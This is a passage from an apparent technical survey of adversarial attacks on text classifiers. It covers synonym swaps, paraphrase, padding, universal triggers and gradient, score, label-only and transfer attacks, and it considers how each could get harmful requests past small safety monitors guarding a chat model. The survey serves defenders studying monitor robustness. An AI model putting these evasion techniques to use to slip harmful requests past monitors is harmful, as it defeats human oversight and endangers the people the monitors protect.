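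Nobody rated the whole texts, and the calculation treats the swaps as independent. Some texts are surely easier to reword than others, so acceptable swaps will tend to occur in the same texts. At the extreme, if all of TextFooler's acceptable swaps were in the same quarter of the texts, about a quarter of the texts would pass instead of 4%. Hauser and colleagues believe the calculation instead overestimates how many texts would pass, because people are less likely to accept a text with several changes even when each change is acceptable alone.

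In the largest survey, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) recruited 378 people to read short reviews in full, either unaltered or altered by one of nine programs. Participants gave the correct sentiment for 88.8% of the unaltered reviews and 71.9% of the altered ones. The table compares the four programs that appear in both this study and the one by Hauser and colleagues. The success rates and ratings of single swaps come from Hauser and colleagues, and the last column comes from Dyrmishi and colleagues.

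| Attack | Source of new words | Success on AG News | Swaps that kept the meaning | Altered reviews with correct label from readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Adjusted word vectors | 85.0% | 24% | 85.9% |
| PWWS | WordNet | 65.0% | 13% | 74.8% |
| BERT-Attack | Language model | 79.4% | 7% | 71.1% |
| BAE | Language model | 14.3% | 3% | 55.4% |

The last two columns rank the programs in the same order, but their values differ enormously because they measure different things. A negative review can change a good deal in meaning and still be negative. Morris and colleagues give an example in which TextFooler turned "a grating, emaciated flick" into "a grates, lanky flick". Few people would say the two mean the same thing, but the second still sounds like a complaint. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, readers gave TextFooler's reviews the correct sentiment almost as often as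 the originals, but rated their preservation of meaning at only 2.47 out of 4.

Dyrmishi and colleagues found that reviews with more altered words kept less of their meaning, but that readers were no worse at recognising the sentiment. Hauser's formula, in which every extra swap lowers the chance of passing, is therefore a poor model of whether a text keeps its label, though it may be a fair model of whether it keeps its exact meaning.

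TextFooler succeeds on 86.6% of one-sentence film reviews if it only has to flip the classifier's label. Its success rate is about 80% if people must also still give the altered review its original label, which they do 92% of the time according to Jin and colleagues. Under the strict limits of Morris and colleagues, the rate is 10.6%. All three figures are reasonable, and which one a defender needs depends on the attacker's goal.

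### Why automatic checks let bad swaps through

TextFooler's sentence check compares each new version of a text with the version before the latest swap, not with the original, so the text can drift far from the original in small steps. When Hauser and colleagues kept the same threshold but compared each version with the original, the attack's success rate fell from 85% to 25% on AG News and from 90% to 49% on Yelp.

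The lists of candidate replacements are poor to begin with. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 swaps that PWWS had made in AG News. They used software to identify the sense of each original word, then looked up its synonyms for that sense in WordNet. Only 20.2% of the replacements were among those synonyms, while 75.4% were synonyms for a different sense of the word. For example, WordNet lists both "commend" and "urge" as synonyms of "recommend", but only "commend" roughly keeps the meaning of "I highly recommend it".

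The word vectors that TextFooler relies on did even worse by this standard. On average, 0.22 of a word's 30 nearest neighbours were synonyms in the right sense, and 27 had no relation to the word in WordNet. When BERT suggested words to fill the gap, only 0.08 out of 30 were synonyms in the right sense.

However, WordNet may leave out loose equivalents that readers would accept, and Chiang and Lee did not ask any readers. The software that assigned the senses must also have made some mistakes. These problems may explain part of the gap between Chiang and Lee's 20% and the 74.8% of PWWS reviews whose sentiment readers still recognised.

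Raising the similarity limits does not fully solve the problem. Chiang and Lee found that word similarity separated true synonyms from opposites almost perfectly, but hardly separated them from synonyms in the wrong sense. Different forms of the same word, such as "recommend" and "recommends", scored higher than true synonyms, so a stricter limit mostly leaves ungrammatical word forms. The grammar checker that Morris and colleagues added misses many of these. When Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.4 wrong verb forms into each text, the checker reported about one error per text.

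Sentence encoders can also easily miss a change in meaning, because a sentence with one changed word still shares all its other words with the original. In the same study, replacing words with their opposites lowered the similarity score about as little as replacing them with synonyms. Even replacing ten words with random common ones left the score at roughly 0.8, and many attacks accept any sentence that scores above a threshold of 0.85 or lower.

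When an attack changes a classifier's answer, the mistake may be the sentence encoder's rather than the classifier's. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) gives an example in which a program changed "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down". The encoder gave the pair a similarity score of 0.93. The classifier had to judge whether the sentence followed from a description of two bearded men sitting side by side, and it correctly changed its answer from yes to no. An attack that relied on the encoder's score would record this as a classifier failure.

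Morris measured how often such cases occur by swapping words for their opposites and counting how many altered texts still passed the encoder's threshold. At any given threshold, ordinary synonym attacks flipped the label more than twice as often as the swaps with opposites passed. He infers that most reported successes are probably real classifier errors. The comparison is indirect, because the two counts come from different searches and neither shows what share of the synonym swaps kept the meaning. But it is some evidence against the claim that nearly all the attacks are invalid.

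### A defence built from the same synonyms

Hauser and colleagues also tried to stop the attacks with a two-stage defence. During training, they replaced up to 40% of the words in each text, chosen by their influence, with random neighbours from TextFooler's word vectors, and trained BERT on both the original and altered texts. This alone cut TextFooler's success rate from 85.0% to 52.4% on AG News and from 90.5% to 29.8% on Yelp.

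The second stage runs when the classifier is in use. It makes eight copies of the incoming text, replaces 40% of the words in each copy at random, and adds up the classifier's scores for the eight copies. An adversarial text depends on a few carefully chosen words, so random changes tend to undo the attack, while an ordinary text has enough other evidence to keep its label. With both stages, TextFooler's success rate fell to 3.9% and 4.4%, and accuracy on unaltered texts dropped by less than one percentage point.

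These figures come from attacks on the classifier without its second stage, which the researchers applied to the results afterwards. They acknowledge that a real attacker would query the whole system, but they did not test that. The success rates below 5% also apply only to attacks that pick words from the same pool of neighbours as the defence. When Hauser and colleagues restricted PWWS to that pool, its success rate on AG News fell from 65% to 16%, before they had added any defence.

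A small monitor would also need about eight times the computation to process eight copies. Randomly replacing 40% of the words could also remove the one word that makes a request harmful, which is the same risk as with the neutral word in spelling correction.

### What attackers need

Much of the dispute so far has been about whether altered texts look natural and keep their exact meaning. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) replied in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* that real attackers have little reason to care whether a text looks natural. Someone who posts abuse wants to get the insult past the filter, and it doesn't matter if readers notice the odd wording. Chen and colleagues therefore prioritize fooling the detector, keeping the harmful meaning and needing few queries over small edits and good grammar, though they grant that fluent spam and fake news will work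 better on their victims.

They tested this view on BERT classifiers for abuse, spam, false information and leaks of sensitive information, with an attacker who saw only the classifiers' final decisions. Human raters scored how much of the harmful meaning survived, from 0 to 2. The table shows the results for toxic text, with success rates on two datasets.

| Attack | Type of change | Success rates | Harmful meaning kept (0–2) |
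|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Words | 10.4% and 12.5% | 0.87 |
| PWWS | Words | 9.9% and 20.2% | 0.94 |
| BERT-Attack | Words | 56.8% and 40.4% | 0.35 |
| DeepWordBug, lighter setting | Characters | 56.4% and 35.9% | 1.45 |
| DeepWordBug, heavier setting | Characters | 85.4% and 57.6% | 1.03 |

TextFooler and PWWS did far worse here than on reviews, partly because they had no scores to guide the search. Chen and colleagues also point out that these classifiers were already very accurate. BERT-Attack had the best success rate of the three word-based programs but destroyed most of the meaning. Chen and colleagues' own crude method, which imitates how ordinary users avoid filters, succeeded on 72.4% and 64.2% of texts and scored 1.98 for meaning.

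Word swaps often remove the insult from toxic text, because the programs replace the words that influence the classifier most, and those are usually the insulting ones. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, a comment about "incompetent idiots" became one about "capable geeks", which the classifier correctly labeled harmless. In another, "imbecile" became "knucklehead", which fooled the classifier while keeping the insult.

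Their annotators found that 88.5% of a sample of 200 altered texts were still toxic, a much more favourable result than Chen and colleagues reported. The sample covered many attacks, some of which only misspelt words. The annotators also judged only whether a text was toxic, and a comment can lose its original meaning and still be toxic.

Zhu and colleagues want altered texts to look natural, because a language model can easily detect those that don't. This is a fair objection to Chen and colleagues, because an attacker can ignore style only as long as the defender does. But a filter for strange wording would also stop many honest users. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, people suspected that a computer had altered 60.3% of the altered reviews and 21.4% of the unaltered ones. A monitor that blocked a fifth of ordinary messages would be useless. Odd wording could still prompt a second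 check by a larger model.

### What counts as an evasion

With a safety classifier, the reader that matters is the protected model. An attack on a monitor that screens requests succeeds if the monitor flagged the original request, passes the altered one, and the protected model's reply to the altered request provides what the original asked for. With *s* for the harm score and *t* for the threshold:

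s(x) > t,  s(x′) ≤ t,  and the reply to x′ answers x

If another monitor screens the replies, the reply has to pass that one as well.

The last condition replaces both older tests. Grammar hardly matters under it, because a capable model can interpret very clumsy English, and stealth matters only if the operator looks for odd wording. But it is stricter about the content of the request, which has to survive in enough detail for the answer to be useful.

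If a program changes "get" to "extract" and "carpet" to "mat" in the harmless question "How do I get red wine out of a wool carpet?", the question sounds strange but the advice will be the same. Changing "wool" to "cotton" leaves a sentence that reads well, but advice for cotton may ruin the wool carpet. Raters who judged single swaps might have rejected the first change and been more lenient about the second.

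An altered request must still ask for the same thing, as well as still deserve the label "harmful". Any negative film review will do for testing a sentiment classifier, but an attacker who wants instructions for one particular thing gains nothing from instructions for another, even if both are dangerous. The 88.5% reported by Zhu and colleagues is therefore too high as a guide to evasions. The 4% reported by Hauser and colleagues is probably too low, since a protected model can often infer from the rest of a request what a badly chosen word was meant to be.

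The usual attack success rate can be much higher than the rate of real evasions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor flags 170 harmful requests and an attack gets altered versions of 85 of them past it. The usual success rate is 50%. But if 40 of the 85 no longer have the same meaning, and the protected model refuses or misunderstands another 20, only 25 are real evasions, or about 15% of the original 170. The tester should also send the unaltered requests to the protected model with the monitor switched off. If the model refuses them anyway, the monitor can't be credited with preventing an answer.

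Running the protected model on every altered request takes time and money, so a tester may want to filter out the obvious failures first. Zhu and colleagues did this with two models that each judged whether a text was toxic, and kept only the texts on which both agreed. This discarded about a third of the examples that reached the filter and raised the share of toxic texts from 88.0% to 94.2%. For harmful requests, the filter would have to compare the altered request with the original, because a check for harm alone would let through requests that are still harmful but have a different meaning.

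None of these studies placed a chat model behind the classifier, so they cannot show what fraction of successful word swaps would be real evasions. They suggest that word swaps will raise a monitor's false negative rate by more than they help an attacker, and that misspellings will usually keep more of the request intact. The most damaging swaps will probably use words that are rare in the monitor's training data but not in the protected model's. TextFooler's replacements were rare in the training data of the classifiers it attacked, and a protected model is trained on far more text than the small classifier in front of it.

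## Paraphrasing and adding text

An attacker can rewrite a whole sentence in ordinary English, or leave it unchanged and surround it with harmless text. Neither method introduces misspellings or odd synonyms for a filter to find. Researchers tried both on older classifiers. Paraphrasing was harder to automate because, until recently, programs often changed a sentence's meaning when they rewrote it.

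### Paraphrase before fluent language models

*Adversarial Example Generation with Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Networks* (Iyyer, Wieting and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that rewrites a sentence to fit a chosen grammatical pattern. The program learned from more than 50 million sentence pairs, each made up of an English sentence from a Czech–English collection and a machine translation of its Czech version into English. The two sentences usually mean the same thing but differ in wording. Given the pattern "prepositional phrase, comma, noun phrase, verb phrase", the program turned "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" into "in watching the child suffer, there is no pleasure". A sentiment classifier labeled the original correctly but mislabeled the rewrite.

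For each test sentence, the researchers tried ten common patterns. They discarded rewrites that shared too few phrases with the original or had a very different sentence vector. They attacked a recurrent network, an older design that processes a sentence one word at a time. At least one rewrite fooled the network on 41.8% of film-review sentences, compared with 20.2% for ten ordinary back-translations. Crowdworkers gave the original label to 77% of a sample of the successful rewrites.

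Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, also translated sentences out of English and back, through French and Portuguese, but checked the meaning more carefully. They scored each rewrite *x′* of a sentence *x* by

S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x))

where *P(x′|x)* is the probability that the round trip produces *x′*. A sentence with many good paraphrases spreads its probability over all of them, so each one gets a low value. Dividing by the probability of getting the original sentence back makes scores comparable between sentences. The researchers used human judgments to set the minimum score, which came out at 0.0008.

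For sentiment, they attacked fastText, a simple classifier that averages the vectors of words and word pairs. In 26% of cases, the program's best rewrite fooled the classifier and kept the meaning, according to a panel of at least ten people. When people chose from the program's top five rewrites, this rose to 33%. People who wrote their own rewrites, with ten attempts each, succeeded in 25% of cases.

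The program then turned successful rewrites into search-and-replace rules. Replacing "is" with "was" flipped 4% of the classifier's correct answers, and replacing "movie" with "film" flipped 2%. Twenty-six experts each reviewed 20 proposed rules and rejected any that changed the meaning. Up to ten accepted rules together flipped 10.9% of correct answers, compared with 3.3% for rules the experts wrote themselves. Once someone has found such rules, applying them requires no further queries to the classifier, so they also give defenders a test that takes little effort.

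Qi, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Style of Text!*, changed the style of a text instead. They used an existing program, built on the 2019 language model GPT-2, to rewrite each text in the style of Shakespeare, the Bible, romantic poetry, song lyrics or tweets. The attack could try up to 50 rewrites per text. If several fooled the classifier, it kept the one whose sentence vector was closest to the original's. The table compares this attack's success rates against BERT with those of Iyyer's program in the same tests.

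| Task | Grammatical patterns | Styles |
|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 52.8% | 91.5% |
| News topics | 33.0% | 58.4% |
| Hate speech | 6.6% | 51.3% |

These figures include many rewrites that changed the meaning. Qi and colleagues had people check 200 successful film-review rewrites from each program. Only 49.5% of the style rewrites and 43% of the pattern rewrites kept the original sentiment. If the 49.5% rate holds for BERT, style transfer produced a valid adversarial example for about 45% of the reviews. The Bible style, for instance, turned "a stunning lyrical work" into "a mighty work of the lord".

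The 43% is also far below the 77% that Iyyer and colleagues reported for the same program. One likely reason is that BERT was more accurate than the recurrent network (91.7% against 83.1% on unaltered reviews). A more accurate classifier makes fewer mistakes on valid rewrites, so a larger share of its changed answers are correct responses to a changed meaning. The larger number of attempts probably contributed too, since each attempt could produce a rewrite with the opposite sentiment.

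Early paraphrasers also gave attackers few options. Back-translation mostly kept the sentence structure. The rewrites in Ribeiro's sentiment test differed from the originals by 9 characters on average, compared with 43 for rewrites by people. Translation models were too inaccurate on long texts, which limited the method to single sentences. Iyyer's program could change the structure, but not every sentence fits every pattern. In a separate check, crowdworkers judged that 18% of its outputs were not paraphrases at all and another 19% were ungrammatical.

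### What fluent language models change

Current language models have largely removed these limits. They can rewrite several paragraphs at once, change both wording and structure, and produce as many versions as the attacker asks for. If each paraphrase of a harmful request had an independent 5% chance of getting past a monitor, there would be a 64% chance that at least one of 20 got past. Real paraphrases of the same request are not independent, so the true figure would be lower.

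Even a small model can write paraphrases that change a guard model's rating. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, had a four-billion-parameter model paraphrase chat replies and discard those it judged to have changed the meaning. They ran the remaining paraphrases through six guard models. Of the replies that a guard model had rated clearly unsafe, between 36% and 75% had at least one paraphrase that it rated safe. Fewer than 1% of the clearly safe replies flipped to unsafe.

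The test measured consistency, not accuracy, so some flips may have corrected false alarms. Rates such as 50%, 60% and 75% also suggest that some guard models had rated only a handful of replies clearly unsafe. The meaning check was also lenient if the paper's opening example is typical. That example treats "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" as equivalent, though only the second mentions anything unsafe.

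The older results suggest that paraphrasing will work less well against a small monitor the more the harm is tied to particular words. Both programs did worst on hate speech. Qi and colleagues guess that abusive words dominate the classifier's decision and are hard to paraphrase away. A request that has to name a particular poison or piece of malware should be similarly hard to disguise. A request that is harmful because of its purpose, such as one for a message to frighten a former partner, needs no telltale word, so indirect wording should get it past a monitor more often.

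### Padding a message with good words

Adding text is an older method and needs no paraphraser. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how many harmless words a spammer has to add to a message to get it past a filter. They trained two filters on about half a million messages that Hotmail users had labelled. Each filter gives every word a weight and flags a message if the weights of its words add up to more than a threshold. Words more typical of honest mail have negative weights, so adding enough of them brings the total below the threshold.

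The table shows how many words had to be added to get half of the blocked spam through. The filters were naive Bayes, which derives its weights from word counts, and maximum entropy, which learns them the same way the final layer of a modern classifier does.

| How the attacker chose the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| By comparing ordinary English with spam, using the best word list | 112 | 149 |
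| With about 3,000 to 4,000 test messages | 59 | 20 |
| With more than 60,000 test messages | 29 | 9 |

The choice of words mattered more than their number. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because spammers were already padding their mail with them. Words that were merely common in English worked, but it took about 850 to 2,100 of them.

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes when nobody was attacking it, but an attacker could defeat it by adding nine well-chosen words. The filter had given a few words very large negative weights, and an attacker could find those words by sending test messages. Lowd and Meek set both filters to a false positive rate of 10%, and found them more vulnerable at 5%. Small monitors usually have to run at 1% or less, so even fewer added words should be enough to defeat them.

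### How harmless text dilutes a harmful signal

A spam filter that adds up weights is unaffected by words with a weight of zero. A classifier that averages is not. If *h* is the average of the vectors *hᵢ* of a message's *n* tokens, the formula for the raw score becomes

z = (1/n) Σ w·hᵢ + b

so each token contributes its own score, *w·hᵢ*, divided by the length of the message. Suppose that a harmful message has ten words, three of which score 4 and the rest 0. The attacker adds 20 words, which are either neutral (0) or mildly reassuring (−0.5). The table compares three ways of combining the scores, with invented thresholds.

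| Added text | Average (flag above 0.5) | Sum (flag above 5) | Highest score (flag above 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2, flagged | 12, flagged | 4, flagged |
| 20 neutral words | 0.4, passed | 12, flagged | 4, flagged |
| 20 reassuring words | 0.07, passed | 2, passed | 4, flagged |

Every row still contains the harmful words. Taking the highest word score would let a single misjudged word in a long harmless message cause a false alarm. Added text could still affect the result, because in an encoder padding can also change the scores of the harmful words themselves.

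Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues (2018) tested padding on seven hate-speech classifiers in *All You Need is "Love"*. They added 10 to 50 random common English words to each hateful comment. F1 for the hate class fell from 0.75 to about 0.5 for two character-based classifiers, and from 0.70 to 0.27 for a recurrent network. Only one classifier was almost unaffected. It had a separate label for comments that were offensive but not hateful. Most of its training data had that label, and everyday words were not evidence for it.

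The paper's title comes from a different test, in which the researchers removed all the spaces from each comment and then added the word "love". The test doesn't show that one friendly word is enough, though people could easily read it that way. The two changes together reduced F1 to 0.01 or less for the five word-based classifiers, but removing the spaces had already done that. For the two character-based classifiers, removing the spaces lowered F1 to 0.54 and 0.56, and adding "love" lowered it only to 0.52 and 0.55. Both changes together also cut Perspective's toxicity scores for nine insulting sentences from 0.88–0.99 to 0.15–0.37, but the paper gives no separate Perspective scores for adding the word alone.

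Gröndahl and colleagues point out that adding a hateful sentence to a friendly comment makes the comment hateful, but adding a friendly sentence to a hateful comment does not make it friendly. Averaging does not capture this asymmetry.

### Distracting sentences

Added text can also mislead a model by competing with the relevant passage. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) studied models that answer a question by picking out words from a paragraph. They considered paraphrasing the paragraph, but decided that most edits to a sentence change its meaning. Instead, they added one sentence that resembled the question but didn't answer it. One question was which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, and the correct answer, given in the paragraph, was John Elway. When they added a sentence about a quarterback called Jeff Dean and "Champ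 Bowl XXXIV", the model answered "Jeff Dean".

For each question, the attack tried adding up to five different sentences and kept the most damaging one. This lowered the average F1 (here the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one) across sixteen models from 75% to 36%. On four of the models, the researchers also added a single sentence chosen at random, without querying the model, and F1 still fell from about 76% to 43%. People's scores on the same texts fell only from 92.6% to 89.2%.

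Jia and Liang call this weakness overstability, meaning that a model can't tell a relevant sentence from one that merely shares words with it. It differs from oversensitivity, where a model's answer changes even though the meaning hasn't, as with paraphrases. A safety classifier doesn't have to pick out an answer, so we can infer little about its performance from the size of the drop. But the result shows that a model can miss the passage that matters even when it gives some words more weight than others.

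Padding should worry the operator of a small monitor more than any other alteration so far. It leaves every word of the request in place, so the protected model only has to find the request and answer it. Classifiers that average over tokens should fail first, and the linear probe that missed 99% of attacks in very long prompts fits this prediction. Splitting a prompt into segments limits the damage but doesn't prevent it. In the invented example, padding that fills a 512-token segment would still reduce the average from 1.2 to 0.02. Attackers of guard models have since extended the method by padding with whole documents.

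### Why a limit on edits covers neither

The rewritten review about watching a child suffer has nearly the same words as the original, but all nine positions hold a different word. A perturbation set of in-place synonyms would therefore leave it out, and a certificate that covers only a few edits offers no protection against it. Raising the limit to nine replacements would include the rewrite, but also every other nine-word sentence in English, and most of those mean something else. Paraphrases are defined by their meaning, which no program can yet check reliably enough to list all the paraphrases of a sentence.

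Padding is easier to define, since the set contains every text that includes the original message unchanged. But the texts can be any length, and there are 10^150 ways to add just 50 words from a list of 1,000. Some padded texts should also be labeled differently from the original. If a teacher pastes in a threatening message from a pupil and asks how to report it, the request is harmless even though it contains the whole threat.

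## What the attacker can see: gradients, scores, labels or a substitute model

Most older attacks were searches that used the classifier's output to choose what to try next, so their success depended on how much of that output the attacker could see. An attacker with the classifier's weights can see the most, while others see only its scores or only its labels. An attacker who can't query the classifier at all has to practise on a substitute model.

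### With the weights

An attacker who works by trial has to run the classifier once for every change. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, showed how to estimate the effect of every possible change from a single run and its gradient. Training a classifier involves a number called the loss, *L*, which grows as the classifier's answer moves away from the correct label. The gradient of the loss normally shows how to adjust the weights. An attacker who has the weights can instead compute the gradient *g* for a token's vector, which shows how fast the loss would rise if that vector moved slightly in each direction. Replacing token *a* with token *b* moves the vector from *e(a)* to *e(b)*, so the estimate is a dot product:

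change in L ≈ (e(b) − e(a)) · g

HotFlip applied this idea mainly to single characters. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) used the version above, with the vectors a model has learned for its tokens.

Suppose these vectors had only two dimensions. A film review calls the film's situations "contrived", and a classifier correctly labels the review negative. The vector for "contrived" is (1, 2), and the gradient at that position is (0.5, −1). The table compares three replacements for the word, with invented numbers.

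| Replacement | Vector | Difference from "contrived" | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| engineered | (2, 1) | (1, −1) | 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 |
| artificial | (3, 2) | (2, 0) | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| forced | (0, 3) | (−1, 1) | −0.5 − 1 = −1.5 |

The attacker would try "engineered" first. "Forced" would probably make the classifier more confident that the review is negative.

One gradient computation estimates how the loss would change for every possible replacement at every position in the text. For a 20-word review and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, that covers 600,000 replacements, each of which would otherwise need a separate run of the model. But an estimate can be badly wrong, because the formula treats the loss as linear and replacing a word is a large change. HotFlip therefore keeps the ten most promising versions of the text at each step and computes a new gradient for each.

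Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a character-level network that sorted news by topic. HotFlip could change up to 10% of the characters in a text. It fooled the network on more than 90% of texts, even when an attack counted as a success only if the network was at least 90% confident in the wrong topic. Changing "mood" to "mooP" moved a story about Soweto from world news to science and technology.

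Word swaps were much harder. When replacements had to be close synonyms, changing one or two words fooled a sentiment classifier on only 2% of the sentences it had classified correctly. Gradients reduce the compute needed to search a perturbation set, but they don't help if the set contains few texts that fool the classifier.

In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) used gradients to choose word swaps against toxicity classifiers built on BERT and on RoBERTa, a similar encoder. The attack succeeded on 33% to 69% of the test texts. The paper also reports near-zero accuracy under attack, but this figure covers only texts on which the attack had already succeeded.

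The success rates are also a poor measure of evasion. One test set had 7,400 comments, of which only 583 were toxic. The attack on BERT succeeded on 5,026 of the 7,400, so at least 4,443 of its successes made a harmless comment look toxic. On another test set, which was about half toxic, the attack succeeded on 69% of texts against BERT and 61% against RoBERTa.

### One phrase for many texts

Wallace and colleagues used gradients to find universal triggers, short phrases that change a classifier's answer on almost any text. Their program starts by putting "the the the" in front of a batch of positive film reviews. It averages the gradient at each of the three positions over the batch, uses the formula to pick better words, and repeats.

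The search found the phrase "zoning tapping fiennes" for a recurrent network. Adding it to the start of positive reviews lowered the network's accuracy on them from 86.2% to 29.1%. A single word lowered accuracy to 46%, and ten words lowered it to 13%. The researchers had excluded words that express sentiment, so the phrase contains no criticism that could justify a negative label.

Finding a trigger requires the model's weights, but anyone can then paste it in front of a text without sending test messages. Like the padding in spam, a trigger leaves the original message intact. Filtering out gibberish would be only a partial defence, since *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) describes triggers that look natural to people. The adversarial suffixes that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023 to make chat models comply with harmful requests use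 the same idea. According to *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023), they also worked on several models whose weights were secret.

Some triggers worked because of patterns in the training data. In SNLI, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, adding "nobody" to the start of the second sentence cut accuracy on pairs where it did follow from about 90% to below 1% on three networks, one of which was not used in the search. Triggers for contradictory pairs lowered accuracy by only 8 to 19 percentage points on average. Wallace and colleagues found that the triggers matched known biases in the dataset. A small monitor could have the same weakness if a phrase in its training data appeared almost only in harmless texts.

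### With the scores

TextFooler doesn't need gradients, but it needs many queries. Against BERT, Jin and colleagues counted an average of 166 queries for a one-sentence film review, 1,134 for a full review and 4,403 for a long news article, or between five and eight queries per word. TextFooler uses one query per word to rank the words by influence and the rest to try synonyms.

The ranking matters a great deal. Jin and colleagues replaced it with a random choice of words but still changed the same share of each text. The table shows BERT's accuracy.

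| Task | No attack | Random words | Most influential words |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence film reviews (MR) | 86.0% | 68.3% | 11.5% |
| News topics (AG News) | 94.2% | 80.8% | 12.5% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI) | 89.4% | 59.2% | 4.0% |

On film reviews, the attack succeeded 87% of the time with the ranking and 21% without it. The random version still used scores to choose among the synonyms for each word, so an attack without scores would probably have done worse with the same number of changes.

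### With only the labels

An operator can easily hide a classifier's scores, as *TextDecepter* (2020) points out. Without scores, TextFooler gets little information from removing one word from a correctly classified text, because the label rarely changes.

Other attacks avoid the problem by working backwards. The one by Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020), in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, has three stages:

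1. It replaces randomly chosen words with random near-synonyms until the label changes, and gives up once it has replaced 30% of the words.
2. It puts the original words back one at a time for as long as the label stays wrong.
3. It tries other synonyms for the words that are still changed. A genetic search keeps the versions that have the wrong label and are most similar to the original.

After the first stage, the text is close to the point where the label changes, so changing a single word can change the label. If restoring an original word brings back the correct label, replacing that word was important to the attack. *TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used this to build up a ranking of words from labels alone.

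Maheshwary and colleagues lowered BERT's accuracy to 7.4% on one-sentence film reviews and 1.1% on full reviews, which is lower than with TextFooler, and they changed fewer words. But they set no limit on queries, and one text can take thousands. Their genetic search runs for up to 100 rounds with 30 versions of the text, and may test 50 synonyms each time it changes a word. When Yu and colleagues limited the same attack to 2,000 queries, its success rate was 77% on full reviews and 55% on news, compared with about 99% and 94% in the original tests. Yu and colleagues' own method reached 82% and 63%.

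Later attacks need far fewer queries. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared label-only attacks with TextFooler, which could still see scores, under the same limits. The label-only attacks all began with the same random stage, so they had the same success rate and differed only in how well they repaired the text afterwards. The last two columns show how many words remained changed after the 2020 attack and after the new attack, LBA.

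| Task | Queries allowed | Success, labels only | Success, TextFooler with scores | Words changed, 2020 attack | Words changed, LBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence film reviews | 50 | 90.7% | 13.7% | 31.0% | 14.0% |
| One-sentence film reviews | 150 | 94.6% | 73.2% | 24.1% | 12.1% |
| News topics | 100 | 78.0% | 16.1% | 39.3% | 14.3% |
| News topics | 300 | 87.7% | 55.9% | 29.0% | 12.7% |
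| Full film reviews | 400 | 87.3% | 40.3% | 22.9% | 4.2% |
| Full film reviews | 1,000 | 93.3% | 75.0% | 18.8% | 3.7% |

Attacks with less information succeeded more often because TextFooler often ran out of queries before it had finished. It uses its first queries to rank words and then changes one word at a time. The random stage changes many words at once and soon produces a text that the classifier mislabels, though the text is often badly damaged. The attack then uses its remaining queries to repair it.

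The repairs only partly worked on short texts. Guo and colleagues asked ten volunteers to label reviews produced by the attacks under the middle query limit (100 for short reviews and 700 for full ones). They chose the original sentiment for 70.4% of LBA's short reviews and 90.6% of its full reviews, compared with 62.8% and 64.4% for the 2020 attack.

A harmful request is probably harder to repair than a film review, because random synonyms can easily change what the attacker is asking for. An attacker who needs a useful answer will therefore probably need more queries than the table shows.

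### With no access to the classifier

An attacker who can't query the target can make adversarial examples against another classifier and hope that they transfer to the target. Jin and colleagues tested this with film reviews altered by TextFooler. Each row of the table shows how accurately the other classifiers labelled reviews that had fooled the classifier on the left.

| Reviews that fooled | Convolutional network | Recurrent network | BERT |
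|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered reviews) | 89.2% | 89.8% | 90.9% |
| Convolutional network | – | 84.9% | 90.2% |
| Recurrent network | 74.9% | – | 87.9% |
| BERT | 84.1% | 85.1% | – |

Accuracy stayed between 75% and 90%. Reviews that had fooled the convolutional network had almost no effect on BERT. The SNLI examples transferred better, leaving the other classifiers between 49% and 68% accurate. Some of the apparent errors, however, may have been correct answers for texts whose meaning had changed.

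Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, measured how often adversarial examples made against one classifier fooled another, across 63 classifiers. Tokenization affected transfer most, followed by the type of network. On news topics, examples made against older networks fooled BERT and its relatives 17% to 19% of the time, compared with 40% for examples made against another member of the BERT family. Many small monitors are built from the same few public encoders, so the 40% figure is probably the better guide for them.

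Yuan and colleagues also combined six classifiers to find word-replacement rules that would fool almost any classifier. With no queries to the target, these rules fooled BERT on 33% of news texts. PWWS, which takes its synonyms from WordNet, also reached 33% but needed 178 queries per text. On short film reviews, the rules succeeded 58% of the time and PWWS 79%. But they trained their six classifiers on the same data as the targets, and an outsider would not normally have a private monitor's training data.

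### Copying the classifier first

An attacker can get a better substitute by training it on the target's outputs. In *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, He, Lyu and colleagues (2021) sent ordinary reviews or news articles to a BERT classifier and fine-tuned a second BERT on the scores the first one returned. The texts came from different sources than the target's training data. The copies were 0.2 to 8.9 percentage points less accurate than the originals.

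The researchers then used each copy's gradients to choose which words to misspell, and tested the misspelt texts on the original classifier. The table shows how often the original misclassified them when the copy had learned from scores and when it had learned only from labels. The costs are estimates based on Google's prices at the time.

| Task | Queries | Cost | Misclassified, copy trained on scores | Misclassified, copy trained on labels |
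|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot reviews | 22,142 | $22 | 48.6% | 40.2% |
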